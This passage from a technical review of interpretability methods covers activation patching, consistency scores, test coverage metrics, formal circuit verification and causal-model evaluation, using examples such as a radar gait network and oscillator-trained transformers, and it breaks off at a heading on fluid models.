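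x′₁ = x₁  
x′ₜ = x′ₜ₋₁ + α × (radial movement) + (sideways movement)

If a marker moves 3 cm away from the radar and 1 cm sideways, then α = 0.5 makes it move 1.5 cm away and 1 cm sideways. With α = 0 it moves only sideways, and with α = −1 it moves 3 cm towards the radar. The scaling is approximate because the radial direction comes from the original path, which the edited path gradually departs from.

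This method avoids the jerky motion of the earlier car example, but it can still produce impossible bodies. Suppose a 30 cm forearm swings about a fixed elbow from hanging straight down to pointing at a distant radar. The hand moves 30 cm towards the radar and 30 cm up. With α = 0.3, it moves only 9 cm towards the radar but still 30 cm up, so it ends 9 cm from the elbow. The Doppler law still applies to this motion because it holds for any set of moving points, but the motion lies outside the support of the data.

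### Scoring the response to speed

For each α, Chen and colleagues summarise the network's response over all the windows, the 256-frame segments of the recordings. If zᵢ is the network's centroid for window i and zᵢ(α) its centroid for the edited version, the slope is

m(α) = Σ zᵢ zᵢ(α) / Σ zᵢ²

Suppose three windows have centroids of 10, −20 and 30 Hz, and at α = 0.5 the network gives 6, −9 and 14 Hz. The slope is (60 + 180 + 420)/(100 + 400 + 900) = 0.47, close to the 0.5 that the law predicts. Each window is weighted by its squared centroid, so the 30 Hz window counts nine times as much as the 10 Hz one.

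The law's slope at each α is approximately α. The consistency score is the explained variance from the previous formula, computed with the network's slopes instead of its responses and the law's slopes instead of its predictions. The whole network scored 0.988 out of a maximum of 1.

Some of this agreement is automatic. At α = 1 the edit reproduces the original walk, so every zᵢ(α) equals zᵢ and the slope is exactly 1 for any network. The method therefore passes the first consistency test by construction, and a scaling of 1 can't reveal a fault. The slope also compares the network only with itself, so the slopes and the score would be the same if all its frequencies were 50% too high. The score tests whether frequency is proportional to velocity, and a researcher would have to check the constant 2/λ separately.

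The slope at α = 1 is fixed, so the saturation example needs larger numbers to apply here. If the scalings are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the network's slopes are −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1, the score is again 0.8 on all five scalings and 1 on the middle three.

### When errors cancel

Pooling the windows can hide errors completely. Suppose two windows have the same baseline centroid, z, and respond to a scaling of α with 2αz and 0. The pooled slope is

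(z × 2αz + z × 0) / (z² + z²) = α

so the score is perfect. Yet the first window's response is twice what the law predicts, and the second gives no Doppler shift at any speed.

This pair would fail the first consistency test. At α = 1 the edited and original inputs are identical, so both windows should return z, but they return 2z and 0, which is impossible for an actual network. The contradiction goes away if the first window returns (2α − 1)z and the second returns z at every α. Both then return z at α = 1, and the pooled slope is still α. The edit has no effect on the second window's response, but the first window's response changes twice as much as the law predicts, so the two errors cancel in the pooled slope. At α = 0, where the law predicts 0 for both, they return −z and z.

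Chen and colleagues plot one 30-second clip at α = 0.3. The network's centroid keeps its shape over time but shrinks towards zero, as the law predicts, which is evidence against severe cancellation in that clip. Calculating the error for each window before averaging would be a stronger check, because errors in opposite directions would add up instead of cancelling.

### Which components carry the response?

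The score of 0.988 comes from editing inputs and observing outputs, so it measures the network's behaviour, not its internal workings. To study those workings, Chen and colleagues divide the network into 18 components, which are its attention heads and feed-forward blocks (the parts of a layer that process each position separately). They then patch groups of components, with the original window as the base and the edited window as the source.

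In the *sufficiency* test, only the chosen group receives activations from the edited window. If the group carries the response, the score should stay close to 0.988. In the *necessity* test, every other component receives those activations and the chosen group keeps its original ones, so the score should fall. The deviation for each test is 0.988 minus the new score. A group counts as consistent at a level such as 90% if its sufficiency deviation is at most 10% of 0.988 and its necessity deviation is at least 90% of 0.988.

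They built the groups by repeatedly adding the component that most improved sufficiency, then removing any that turned out to be unneeded. They checked necessity only afterwards. As a control, they repeated the patches with activations from a different, randomly chosen window at the same α:

| Components in the group | Sufficiency deviation | With random source | Necessity deviation | With random source |
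|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.49 | 1.82 | 1.89 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 2.11 | 2.43 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 2.39 | 3.08 | 2.17 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 2.52 | 3.19 | 2.03 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 3.05 | 3.50 | 3.23 |

The nine-component group, half of the network, recovers 91% of the original score. Seven of the nine components are in the layer that relates frames to one another, as are all three components of the smallest group. This makes sense because computing a velocity requires comparing positions at different times.

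Deviations can exceed 1 because the score has no lower limit. A network that ignored the edit would have a slope of 1 at every α. With scalings spread evenly from −1.16 to 1.16, the range Chen and colleagues use, it would score about −2.2, a deviation of about 3.2. The necessity deviation of 3.50 is therefore roughly what we would expect if the other nine components carried almost none of the response.

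By the same calculation, the 90% threshold for necessity is lenient because it requires a deviation of only 0.89. A group could meet it while the rest of the network kept nearly half of the normal response, if that remaining response followed a straight line through the unedited point. The measured value is far above the threshold, so this leniency doesn't affect this result, but it could affect others. The 91% is also a score rather than the size of the response. A straight-line response only 82% as steep as the law's would score about the same.

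The random-source control is most informative for sufficiency. Patching the same nine components from the wrong window raises the deviation from 0.09 to 3.05, so the result depends on information about the particular walk. For necessity, the control adds little because the difference is small (3.50 against 3.23).

The search doesn't rule out other groups of heads that would do as well. Chen and colleagues suggest that some heads may be redundant, because one head that joins the group only at the 90% level concentrates on the earliest frames much as a head in the smallest group does.

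### Attention patterns and values

An attention head's *attention pattern* determines how much each frame draws on each of the others, and its *values* are the information drawn. Chen and colleagues patched these separately in the seven attention heads in the group. Taking only the patterns from the edited window gave a sufficiency deviation of 0.35, while taking only the values gave 1.31. When they patched each head alone, patterns also mattered more than values in five of the six heads that relate frames.

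They conclude that the patterns alone are enough to recover the response. However, a deviation of 0.35 leaves a score of 0.64, which would pass at their 60% level but not at 70%. So the patterns account for most of the response to a change in speed, and the values or their interaction with the patterns account for the rest, which is substantial.

Chen and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the network calculates velocity by comparing positions in two frames, and uses attention to set the gap between them. Faster motion suits a shorter gap. Consistent with this interpretation, one of the heads in the smallest group attends mainly to the earliest frames in a window and another to the latest. But these patterns are averages over 200 windows, so they don't show that the gap changes with speed. A direct test would measure whether the gap shrinks as α increases.

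The study also trained linear probes to read each marker's radial velocity from the activations. Before the layer that relates frames, the probe explained only 2% of the variance in velocity. A probe on any single head in the group explained at most 21%, but a probe on all of them together explained 76%, so the information is spread across the heads. A probe on the nine components outside the group still explained 35%, even though patching them hardly changed the output. Probing alone would have suggested that these components help process velocity.

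### Sideways motion and high speeds

A law also implies that some changes should have no effect. To test this, Chen and colleagues removed all radial movement and scaled the sideways movement instead. The whole network and the nine-component group both showed small responses, as the law predicts. At α = 0 the body is still, so there should be no Doppler shift. The whole network met this condition, the nine-component group deviated slightly, and the other nine components deviated substantially.

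The consistency score can't measure agreement when the law predicts the same response at every α, because the predictions then have no spread and the formula divides by zero. Chen and colleagues therefore show the response curves. An absolute error in hertz would allow a numerical comparison.

Chen and colleagues limited the main tests to scalings α between −1.16 and 1.16. The limit of 1.16 is the highest radial velocity the radar can measure (2.6 m/s) divided by the highest body-level velocity in the training data (2.24 m/s). Within these limits, the whole network followed the law closely. The nine components followed it best when α was between 0 and 1, and departed from it sooner when α was negative. Chen and colleagues suggest that other components may help handle the reversal of direction.

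Chen and colleagues tried scalings up to 2. Above 1.16, neither the network nor the group followed the law closely. The law still holds at these speeds, but the radar can't measure them and the training data don't contain them, so Chen and colleagues don't attribute the failure to one cause.

Slow windows could help separate the possible causes. The limit of 1.16 depends on the fastest motion, but a walker moving at 0.8 m/s reaches only 1.6 m/s at α = 2, well within the radar's range and the speeds in the training data. If the network also failed on slow windows, high speed alone could not explain the failure, and the unnatural shape of the edited motion would be a more likely cause.

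Chen and colleagues list several limits of their work. They tested one linear law in one small network, and nonlinear laws, laws with several variables or larger models may need different bridges and edits. The framework takes the law as given and doesn't help to choose between candidate laws. Every edit changes the speed of the whole body by the same factor, so they didn't test changes to one limb or to the type of motion. The centroid gives the average frequency of a spectrum but discards its shape, including how widely the power is spread, and other components may be responsible for that spread.

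### What level of causal claim does patching support?

Even a perfect score leaves open how strong a causal claim it supports. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, approach this through a hierarchy developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which distinguishes three kinds of question:

| Level | Question about an activation A and an output B |
|---|---|
| Association | Do A and B vary together? |
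| Intervention | Does changing A change B? |
| Counterfactual | For this particular input, would changing A have changed B? |

Evidence at one level doesn't justify claims at a higher one. Probes provide evidence of association, the first level. Joshi and colleagues place activation patching at the second level, because it measures how an edit changes the output on average over a set of prompts. In their view, patching doesn't show that a component is necessary on a given input, or that it is the only mechanism for a behaviour, since other components might produce the same effect. They recommend testing sufficiency and necessity together, as the radar study does, but consider this only a step towards the stronger claim.

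In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for each. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. Typically, a paper described a patching result as finding "the circuit" for a behaviour. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary and don't conclude that the findings are unreliable. Their method also leans towards finding gaps between claims and evidence, because it assigns a level to common verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use loosely.

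One objection to placing patching below the counterfactual level comes from a difference between networks and patients. In medicine, nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient without the drug, but a researcher can run a network on the same input with and without an edit, keeping everything else the same. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) carries out Pearl's three steps for answering a counterfactual question in this way: infer the background conditions from what happened, change the chosen variable, and work out the consequences. The input supplies the background conditions, and the study makes the change by moving the input and running it through the unchanged network.

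The objection succeeds for claims about activations. If a researcher replaces one vector with another and the answer changes, then that replacement would have changed the answer for that input. The objection is weaker for claims about a variable such as the walker's speed, which, like the car's velocity in the earlier example, can't change without other quantities changing too. Joshi and colleagues say that a counterfactual requires a model of what stays fixed, and leave open when patching a transformer answers a counterfactual question.

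Lorenz and Tull likewise define *counterfactual abstraction* separately from interchange abstraction. It requires the two models to agree on questions that combine the results of several interventions on the same case, such as whether a walker's centroid would have been 15 Hz at half speed and 60 Hz at double speed.

When two windows cancel, with one returning (2α − 1)z and the other returning z, scaling the velocity by α scales the centroid by α on average but not in either window alone. The pooled slope therefore supports only the claim about the average. Chen and colleagues specify what stays fixed in each edit, and their method already requires running the network on every edited window, so reporting the error for each window separately would show for which walks the claim holds individually.

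## How much of the range has been tested?

Agreement between a network and a causal model is evidence mainly about values close to those the researcher tested, even if every counterfactual input was realistic.

### Support and coverage

To check support, a researcher looks for data near each counterfactual, and to check coverage, the researcher looks for a counterfactual near each data point or each part of a stated range.

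Suppose a dataset contains speeds spread evenly from 10 to 30 m/s, and "nearby" means within 1 m/s:

| Speeds tested (m/s) | Tests within the data's range | Data near a test |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 11, 12 | 100% | 15% |
| 12, 20, 28 | 100% | 30% |
| 11, 13, 15, … 29 | 100% | 100% |
| 11, 13, 15, … 39 | 67% | 100% |

Tests can pass every check for support and still miss most of the data. They can also cover all the data and go beyond it, as in the last row.

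Coverage also depends on whether the claim is about a range or a distribution. If 95% of the speeds in another dataset were between 10 and 15 m/s, testing that interval thoroughly would cover 95% of the distribution but only a quarter of the range from 10 to 30 m/s.

### Measuring coverage

For one variable, two simple measures are enough. If the tested values in order are t₁, t₂, … tₙ and the range runs from a to b, then

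occupied bins = (bins that contain a tested value) / (all bins)  
largest gap = the largest of t₁ − a, t₂ − t₁, … and b − tₙ

If ten 2 m/s bins cover the range from 10 to 30 m/s, tests at 10, 11 and 12 m/s fall in 20% of the bins and leave a largest gap of 18 m/s. Tests at 12, 20 and 28 m/s fall in 30% of the bins and leave a largest gap of 8 m/s. Even when every bin contains a test, neighbouring tests can be almost two bin widths apart, as with tests at 10 and 13.9 m/s.

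Both measures count distinct values, not runs. The 2,200 vectors in the verb-bias study had only 22 distinct values of verb bias, so most of them fell in bins that were already filled.

For several variables at once, researchers can borrow a measure from the evaluation of image generators. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, give each real data point a neighbourhood that extends to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other data points. They then define

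coverage = share of data points whose neighbourhood contains a generated sample  
density = (number of times a sample lies in a data point's neighbourhood) / (k × number of samples)

If we replace the generated samples with counterfactuals, density measures support, and nearest-neighbour coverage measures the share of data points that have a test in their neighbourhood. For example, if the data points are at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, with k = 1 and tests at 2.5 and 3.5, the neighbourhoods of 2, 3 and 4 each contain a test, so coverage is 60%. Moving the second test to 4.5 raises coverage to 80%, because the isolated point at 10 has a neighbourhood of radius 6 and so counts as covered, although the nearest test is 5.5 away.

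The score also depends on the number of tests. With N data points and M samples from the same distribution, Naeem and colleagues prove that the expected coverage is

1 − [(N − 1) … (N − k)] / [(M + N − 1) … (M + N − k)]

With k = 5 and 10,000 each of data points and tests, the formula gives 97%. Intervention experiments often have far fewer tests than data points. With 10,000 data points and 100 tests, the formula gives only 5%, even if the tests follow the data's distribution exactly. Raising k to about 300 increases this to 95%, but each neighbourhood then includes the nearest 3% of the data. A coverage score is therefore hard to interpret without k and the two sample sizes.

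The researcher must also choose a distance measure. *Data-Driven Modeling of Noise Time Series with Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) uses dynamic time warping, which lets similar shapes match even when they occur at slightly different times. It is safer to measure distance in the variables that the hypothesis names than between whole activations, which also encode other things. For example, 100 irrelevant dimensions of variance 1 contribute an average of 200 to the squared distance between two random points, while a difference of three standard deviations in speed adds only 9.

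These measures have done poorly in controlled tests. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*, tested six pairs of metrics, including density and coverage, on 14 kinds of artificial data, and every metric failed many of the checks. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) proposes revised versions of density and coverage in response. *CADMA* (2026) argues that measures based on geometry can still overestimate coverage, and that a single number does not show which kind of gap exists. For one or two variables, occupied bins and the largest gap are easier to interpret.

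### Base values and target values

An intervention changes a variable from a base value to a target value. If the range of each is divided into ten bins, there are 100 combinations of base and target bins. A set of tests could include all ten target bins but start every edit from the lowest base bin, which would cover only ten of those combinations.

In the causal model, the output after V is set to 7 does not depend on V's previous value. In a network it may, because an edit can leave part of the old value in place, or because a large edit can push activations outside their natural distribution when a small one would not. Testing the same target value from several starting values can reveal this dependence. In the radar study, the range of scalings from −1.16 to 1.16 doesn't show which pairs of starting and target speeds were tested, because the same scaling takes slow and fast walkers to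 different speeds.

Each added variable multiplies the number of cells. If the output also depends on c, as in V × c, dividing c into ten bins gives 1,000 cells. Setting two variables at once requires bins for two base values and two target values, which gives 10,000 cells. Setting three at once gives a million.

Random pairs fill these cells slowly. If m cells are equally likely, the expected share still empty after n runs is (1 − 1/m)ⁿ:

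| Cells | Runs | Expected share empty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 37% |
| 100 | 300 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 90% |

Real data fill the cells even less evenly. If the lowest and highest bins each contain 1% of the data, an average of one random pair in 10,000 goes from the lowest bin to the highest. To test such large changes, researchers have to choose those pairs deliberately.

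Some cells should stay empty because the base's other characteristics make the target implausible, which is the positivity problem again. The researcher can mark these cells as unsupported so that readers don't mistake them for an oversight. Skipping some supported cells may also be reasonable. For example, 30 runs can test all ten targets from a low, a middle and a high base value. If the error doesn't depend on the base in those runs, it probably doesn't in the cells between them, though this assumes that the error varies smoothly with the base.

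### What 300 passes establish

Any claim about the untested values needs a further argument. The weakest kind is statistical. Suppose a researcher draws 300 interventions at random and every output is within a chosen tolerance of the prediction. If a share p of all possible interventions would fail, the chance of 300 passes is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

At p = 1% this is just under 5%, so the researcher can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of interventions would fail. In general, n passes without a failure give a bound of about 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 passes.

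Failures within this bound can all fall in one part of the range. If speeds are spread evenly between 10 and 30 m/s, the network could fail at every speed above 29.8 m/s and still meet the bound. The bound also requires the draws to be independent. Running ten prompts at each of 30 speeds gives 300 runs but tests only 30 speeds.

The bound applies to the distribution that the researcher sampled, and we can extend it to another distribution only if we know how much the two differ. If the new distribution gives no set of interventions more than five times its old probability, at most 5% of interventions would fail there. If it includes speeds that the old one never produced, the 300 passes give no bound on failures at those speeds.

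A 1% bound for every cell requires 300 passes in each, or 30,000 runs for 100 cells. Even then, some of the 100 bounds could be wrong by chance, because each has only 95% confidence. For 95% confidence that all 100 bounds hold, a simple correction requires 757 passes per cell.

### Bounds from smoothness

A limit on how steeply the outputs can change gives a bound for every value, including rare ones. On a grid with spacing 0.5 that includes both ends of the range, no value is more than 0.25 from a tested one. If the slope of the network's response is at most L₁ in size and the causal model's is at most L₂, the difference between them changes by at most L₁ + L₂ per unit. Therefore

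largest error ≤ largest tested error + (L₁ + L₂) × spacing / 2

If the slopes add up to at most 4, the last term is 4 × 0.25 = 1. If the largest tested error is 0.2, the error is then at most 1.2 anywhere in the range.

The earlier function v + 3 sin(πv), which matches the line y = v at all five bin centres, has a slope of up to 10.4. With the line's slope of 1 and a spacing of 2, the formula allows an error of up to 11.4 between the tested values. The largest actual error is 3, so the bound is loose, but it correctly shows that five perfect results don't rule out errors between the tested values.

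For a guarantee, the slope limit must be derived from the network's weights, which is hard to do for transformers. The limit can't come from the tested values. In this example, the slope between any two neighbouring tests is exactly 1.

Depth is one reason the calculated limit on a network's slope is usually far above the slopes that occur. A simple calculation multiplies the largest amplification possible in each layer, so if each of 32 layers could double a small change, the combined limit would be about 4 billion. Real inputs are unlikely to cause the maximum amplification in every layer at once.

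Attention adds another difficulty because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. The slope of such a product grows with the size of the activations, just as the slope of x², which is 2x, grows with x. The researcher must therefore bound the activations before bounding the slope. Transformers also divide activations by their standard deviation, which can greatly amplify a small change when that deviation is small.

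### Verified circuits

Formal verification replaces one overall slope limit with detailed calculations about a particular region. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply it to *circuits*, which are subsets of a network's components that supposedly produce a behaviour. To test a circuit, researchers usually fix the other components to constants, such as zero or their average activations, and check whether the output stays close to the full network's. Hadad and colleagues require this to hold over a continuous region instead of a list of inputs. They define two properties for a tolerance δ:

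- A circuit is *input-robust* if, with the other components fixed, its output is within δ of the full network's for every input within a distance ε of a set of reference inputs.
- A circuit is *patching-robust* if, on each reference input, its output stays within δ of the full network's when the other components take any activations that inputs in a continuous region produce.

Patching robustness is like an interchange test with infinitely many sources. The circuit processes the reference input while the other components receive activations from any source in the region.

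To certify either property, Hadad and colleagues combine the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input. For patching robustness, they receive different inputs, and the full network supplies the activations of the components outside the circuit. A verification program, α,β-CROWN, then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than δ. It calculates limits on the possible outputs over the region and divides the problem into smaller cases when those limits are too loose.

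A greedy algorithm builds the circuit. It starts with the whole network, works from later layers to earlier ones, and removes a component only if the verifier certifies the circuit that remains. For comparison, Hadad and colleagues ran the same algorithm with each removal checked only on sampled inputs. They then used the verifier to test those circuits over the full region. The table shows the results for input robustness:

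| Network's task | Components | Kept, sampled check | Kept, certified | Sampled circuits found robust | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

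The certified circuits were all robust by construction and only slightly larger. The sampled search took less than a second. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or average activations were robust to patching over the continuous region.

The comparison puts sampling at a disadvantage, because each sampled search used a batch of just three images and a circuit fails verification if it fails at even one point in the region. The 9.5% for the taxiing network therefore doesn't mean that its circuits usually give wrong outputs near the tested images. Hadad and colleagues did not compare certification with hundreds of random tests inside each region, which would have shown how common the failures are.

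Certifying a wider region requires a larger circuit. For handwritten digits, increasing ε from 0.005 to 0.05 raised the average size of the certified circuit from 14.5 to 28.8 of the 31 components. A circuit that large is almost the whole network, so certifying that the two agree shows little. The taxiing network, the only one with a continuous output, needed an average of 7.9 of its 8 components at ε = 0.01.

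A greedy search can also keep unnecessary components. If two components cancel each other out, removing either alone changes the output, so the search keeps both. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen under certain conditions, one of which is that the patching region's activations include every combination of their parts. Real networks may not meet this condition, as with the disc of activations earlier.

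Scale is the main limit, because exact verification can become intractable as networks grow. Even on the digit network, which has 10,479 parameters, the verifier left 1% to 5% of the final robustness checks on the sampled circuits undecided, with a limit of 45 seconds per query. According to Hadad and colleagues, verifiers now routinely handle moderately large image networks, but transformers remain a major challenge.

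The certificates also compare a circuit with its network, not a network with a causal model. In principle, the causal model could replace the circuit in the combined network if the verifier can represent the model's equations. If an edit moves an activation along a straight line, the region would be a line segment with only one free number, which should be much easier to certify than every small change to an image. Hadad and colleagues do not test this case.

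### Finding where a causal model holds

When some interventions fail, the researcher needs to know which inputs cause the failures. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for groups of inputs on which a causal model holds almost perfectly. Their method has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that an ordinary mistake doesn't count against the hypothesis.
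2. Find where the network might represent the variable, using DAS or ordinary patching.
3. Run interchange interventions between all pairs of inputs in a sample. Link two inputs if patching works in both directions, then search for groups in which at least 98% of pairs have a link.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group, or *bucket*, a new input belongs to.

Finding the largest such group is computationally hard, so the search starts from each of the ten inputs with the most links and adds others one at a time. It records the largest group it finds, removes those inputs and repeats on the rest.

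In one experiment, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Li and colleagues tested all pairs of 512 prompts, using about 260,000 interventions, and only 24% of the pairs had a link. The well-explained bucket was mainly questions about the first three statements and the last one.

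The pattern also held for new prompts. When a classifier chose the prompts using only the statement's position, interchange intervention accuracy was 90%, and 81% of pairs had a link. A classifier that used sparse autoencoder features raised these figures to 98% and 97%. The buckets show that the hypothesis is good within a limited domain, although the overall score would have suggested it was poor.

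A second experiment used GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are true or false. The researchers tested whether one location held the final answer, and accuracy was about 78%. The buckets separated inputs by whether "A and B" was true. This suggests that the location holds only C, which equals the answer whenever "A and B" is false.

We can check this explanation with some arithmetic. If the location holds only C, a swap gives the wrong answer when C is false in the source and the two inputs differ in whether "A and B" is true. Each condition is true half the time, so "A and B" is true a quarter of the time, and the failure rate should be

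½ × (2 × ¼ × ¾) = 19%

That predicts an accuracy of 81%, close to the measured 78%. Li and colleagues recovered the rest of the computation by repeating the procedure on "A and B".

A bucket can also score well when the intervention has no effect. Whenever "A and B" is true, the final answer is true, so the causal model predicts that no swap within that bucket changes the answer.

The same problem affects their experiment on the languages spoken in different cities. Overall accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B was 14.3%, but it was about 98% within a bucket of English-speaking cities and within a bucket of Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so the high scores don't show that the location in the network can transfer a language. Li and colleagues conclude that the learned representation separates a few major languages but doesn't represent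 language in general.

For a continuous variable, a researcher could link two inputs if both patched outputs are within a tolerance of the predictions. A bucket in which the speed varies by only 0.1 m/s would then pass almost automatically. The researcher should therefore report how much the variable changes within each bucket and compare the score with that of an intervention that does nothing. Li and colleagues note that they tested mostly single-variable hypotheses, and that large buckets may be harder to find when several variables interact.

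### Publishing a map with the average

An average score depends on both the network and where in the range it was tested. Suppose a network passes every test in 90 of 100 cells but only 20% of tests in the other ten. With equal numbers of tests in each cell, the average is 92%. If 99% of the tests fall in the 90 good cells, the average is 99.2%. Someone whose data are split evenly between the good and bad cells should expect a score of 60%.

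A map of the results lets readers calculate the average that applies to them:

expected score = sum over cells of (share of the reader's cases in the cell) × (score in the cell)

A useful map has the base value on one axis and the target value on the other. Each cell gives the number of tests, the average error and the worst error. Untested cells stay blank, because an error of zero would look like perfect agreement. Unsupported cells have their own mark.

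The averaging method also matters, especially when the score divides the network's change by the predicted change. Suppose the causal model predicts changes of 10 and 0.1, and the network's actual changes are 9 and −0.2. The ratios are 0.9 and −2, which average −0.55. Dividing the sum of the actual changes by the sum of the predicted changes instead gives 8.8/10.1 ≈ 0.87.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares these two ways of averaging scores for circuits and favors adding first, because otherwise a few cases with tiny denominators can dominate the result. But the score from adding first can look good even when the network handles every small change wrongly. On a map, the absolute error avoids both problems. Here the errors are 1 and 0.3, and the case with the very poor ratio has the smaller error.

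A high average can even combine different mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using a mixture of two tasks, adding numbers and recalling which object is in which box. They scored circuits on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches the model with all circuit components ablated:

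| Data used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture scored well on both tasks, but 98% of its connections also appeared in at least one of the two separate circuits. It was largely a combination of the two, which the scores alone would not show. If a network used one method at low speeds and another at high speeds, a search over the whole range could likewise combine both methods into one circuit.

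### Circuits tested on other distributions

Rai and colleagues also tested whether circuits transfer between versions of the same task. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks, varying the wording, complexity or subject, and compared 136 pairs of versions across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other version. In 86 pairs, only one circuit did, and in 7 pairs neither did.

One of these comparisons varied position along an ordered scale. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Transfer weakened steadily with distance. Testing only neighbouring positions would have made the circuit appear to explain a much wider range of positions than it does.

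Other changes to the data matter less. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) varied how common the tokens were but kept the task the same, which was to copy a token from earlier in the prompt. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, but those connections worked across frequencies. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most frequency groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Patching activations between frequency groups also worked.

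Repeated searches at the same frequency also produced different circuits, which means that much of the apparent specialisation came from the search. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In those models, the circuits differed in connections and behaviour.

According to both studies, comparing lists of components is a poor way to judge transfer. Rai and colleagues found a typical overlap between circuits of 0.54 when both transferred and 0.55 when only one did. Researchers instead have to run each circuit on the other data, keeping only the connections in the circuit, because Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection from its components raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

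A circuit can also depend on the particular examples used to find it. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, repeatedly delete random examples, search for a circuit in what remains, and record how often each component appears. A component enters the final circuit only if it appears in more than a share τ of the searches. If p is the probability of deleting each example, the decision about that component is guaranteed, with a chosen level of statistical confidence, to survive any

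r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p

additions, deletions or replacements in the dataset, rounded down. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, r is 5. With p = 0.5 it is 0, so a useful guarantee requires searches that still work on a small fraction of the data.

A change from slow to fast speeds would involve far more than five edits, and a component can be stable without being part of the right explanation. The evidence that these circuits transfer better comes from experiments on shifted image datasets, where their accuracy was up to 56% higher than that of ordinary circuits, with up to 41% fewer neurons.

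*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) points out that a network processes a given input the same way whichever distribution the input came from. If a researcher finds one circuit on each of two overlapping distributions, and the circuits disagree on the shared inputs, at least one of them is therefore an incomplete description of the network. If the variable is speed, for example, the researcher could find one circuit using 10 to 22 m/s and another using 18 to 30 m/s, then test both between 18 and 22 m/s before testing each on the rest of the other's range.

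## What have interventions on models of physical and time-series data shown?

Networks that predict physical systems take measurements as inputs, which researchers can vary smoothly. When the governing equation is known, researchers can also calculate the correct response to each change. Few studies have done both. Most show that an edit moves the output in the expected direction, but don't show whether it moves by the right amount.

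### An oscillator with a known answer

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained 25 small transformers on a harmonic oscillator, such as a mass on a spring. Each network receives a series of positions x and velocities v at equal time steps Δt and predicts the next pair. Without friction, the exact answer is

x′ = x cos(ωΔt) + (v/ω) sin(ωΔt)  
v′ = v cos(ωΔt) − ωx sin(ωΔt)

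where ω is the frequency of the oscillation. The network receives neither ω nor Δt, so it has to infer their effect from the series. The four coefficients that multiply x and v form a matrix called the *matrix exponential*. The researchers compared it with two approximate methods that use other coefficients.

The methods nearly agree when time steps are short. At ωΔt = 0.1, the exact first coefficient is 0.995 and the crudest approximation gives 1. At ωΔt = 2, the exact value is −0.42, but the approximation still gives 1. The time steps used in training ranged up to a full cycle, so the methods could be told apart.

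To intervene, Kantamneni and colleagues fitted a linear map from the coefficients to the activation, generated an activation from chosen coefficients, and inserted it into the network. When they generated the activation from the original coefficients of the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 networks still predicted better than guessing. The errors were about ten times smaller than with the other two methods.

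They then changed Δt or ω, recalculated the coefficients, and checked whether the network predicted as if its input had the new value. For example, with ω = 2, x = 1, v = 0 and a time step of π/4, the next position is 0 and the next velocity is −2. If the edit halves the time step, the network should instead predict a position of 0.71 and a velocity of −1.41, although its input is unchanged.

In the two networks the paper shows, edits based on the matrix exponential gave the most accurate predictions. This is stronger evidence than a shift in the expected direction, because the matrix exponential specifies the size of each change. But the paper multiplied each Δt by a random factor with mean 1 and plotted the average error against the spread of the factors. The plot combines longer and shorter steps, so it doesn't show how the output changes with Δt, and it could hide that a network handles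 only longer or only shorter steps correctly.

In a simpler task, the networks had to infer w in y = wx, and the researchers tried to set w to 0.5. The edit worked fully in four of 25 networks and partly in five. Some of the partial successes gave both 0.5 and −0.5, because those networks encoded w², which is 0.25 for either value. With friction added to the oscillator, the matrix exponential explained at most 0.16 of the activation variance, down from 0.78, so Kantamneni and colleagues are cautious about extending their result.

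### Steering a model of fluids

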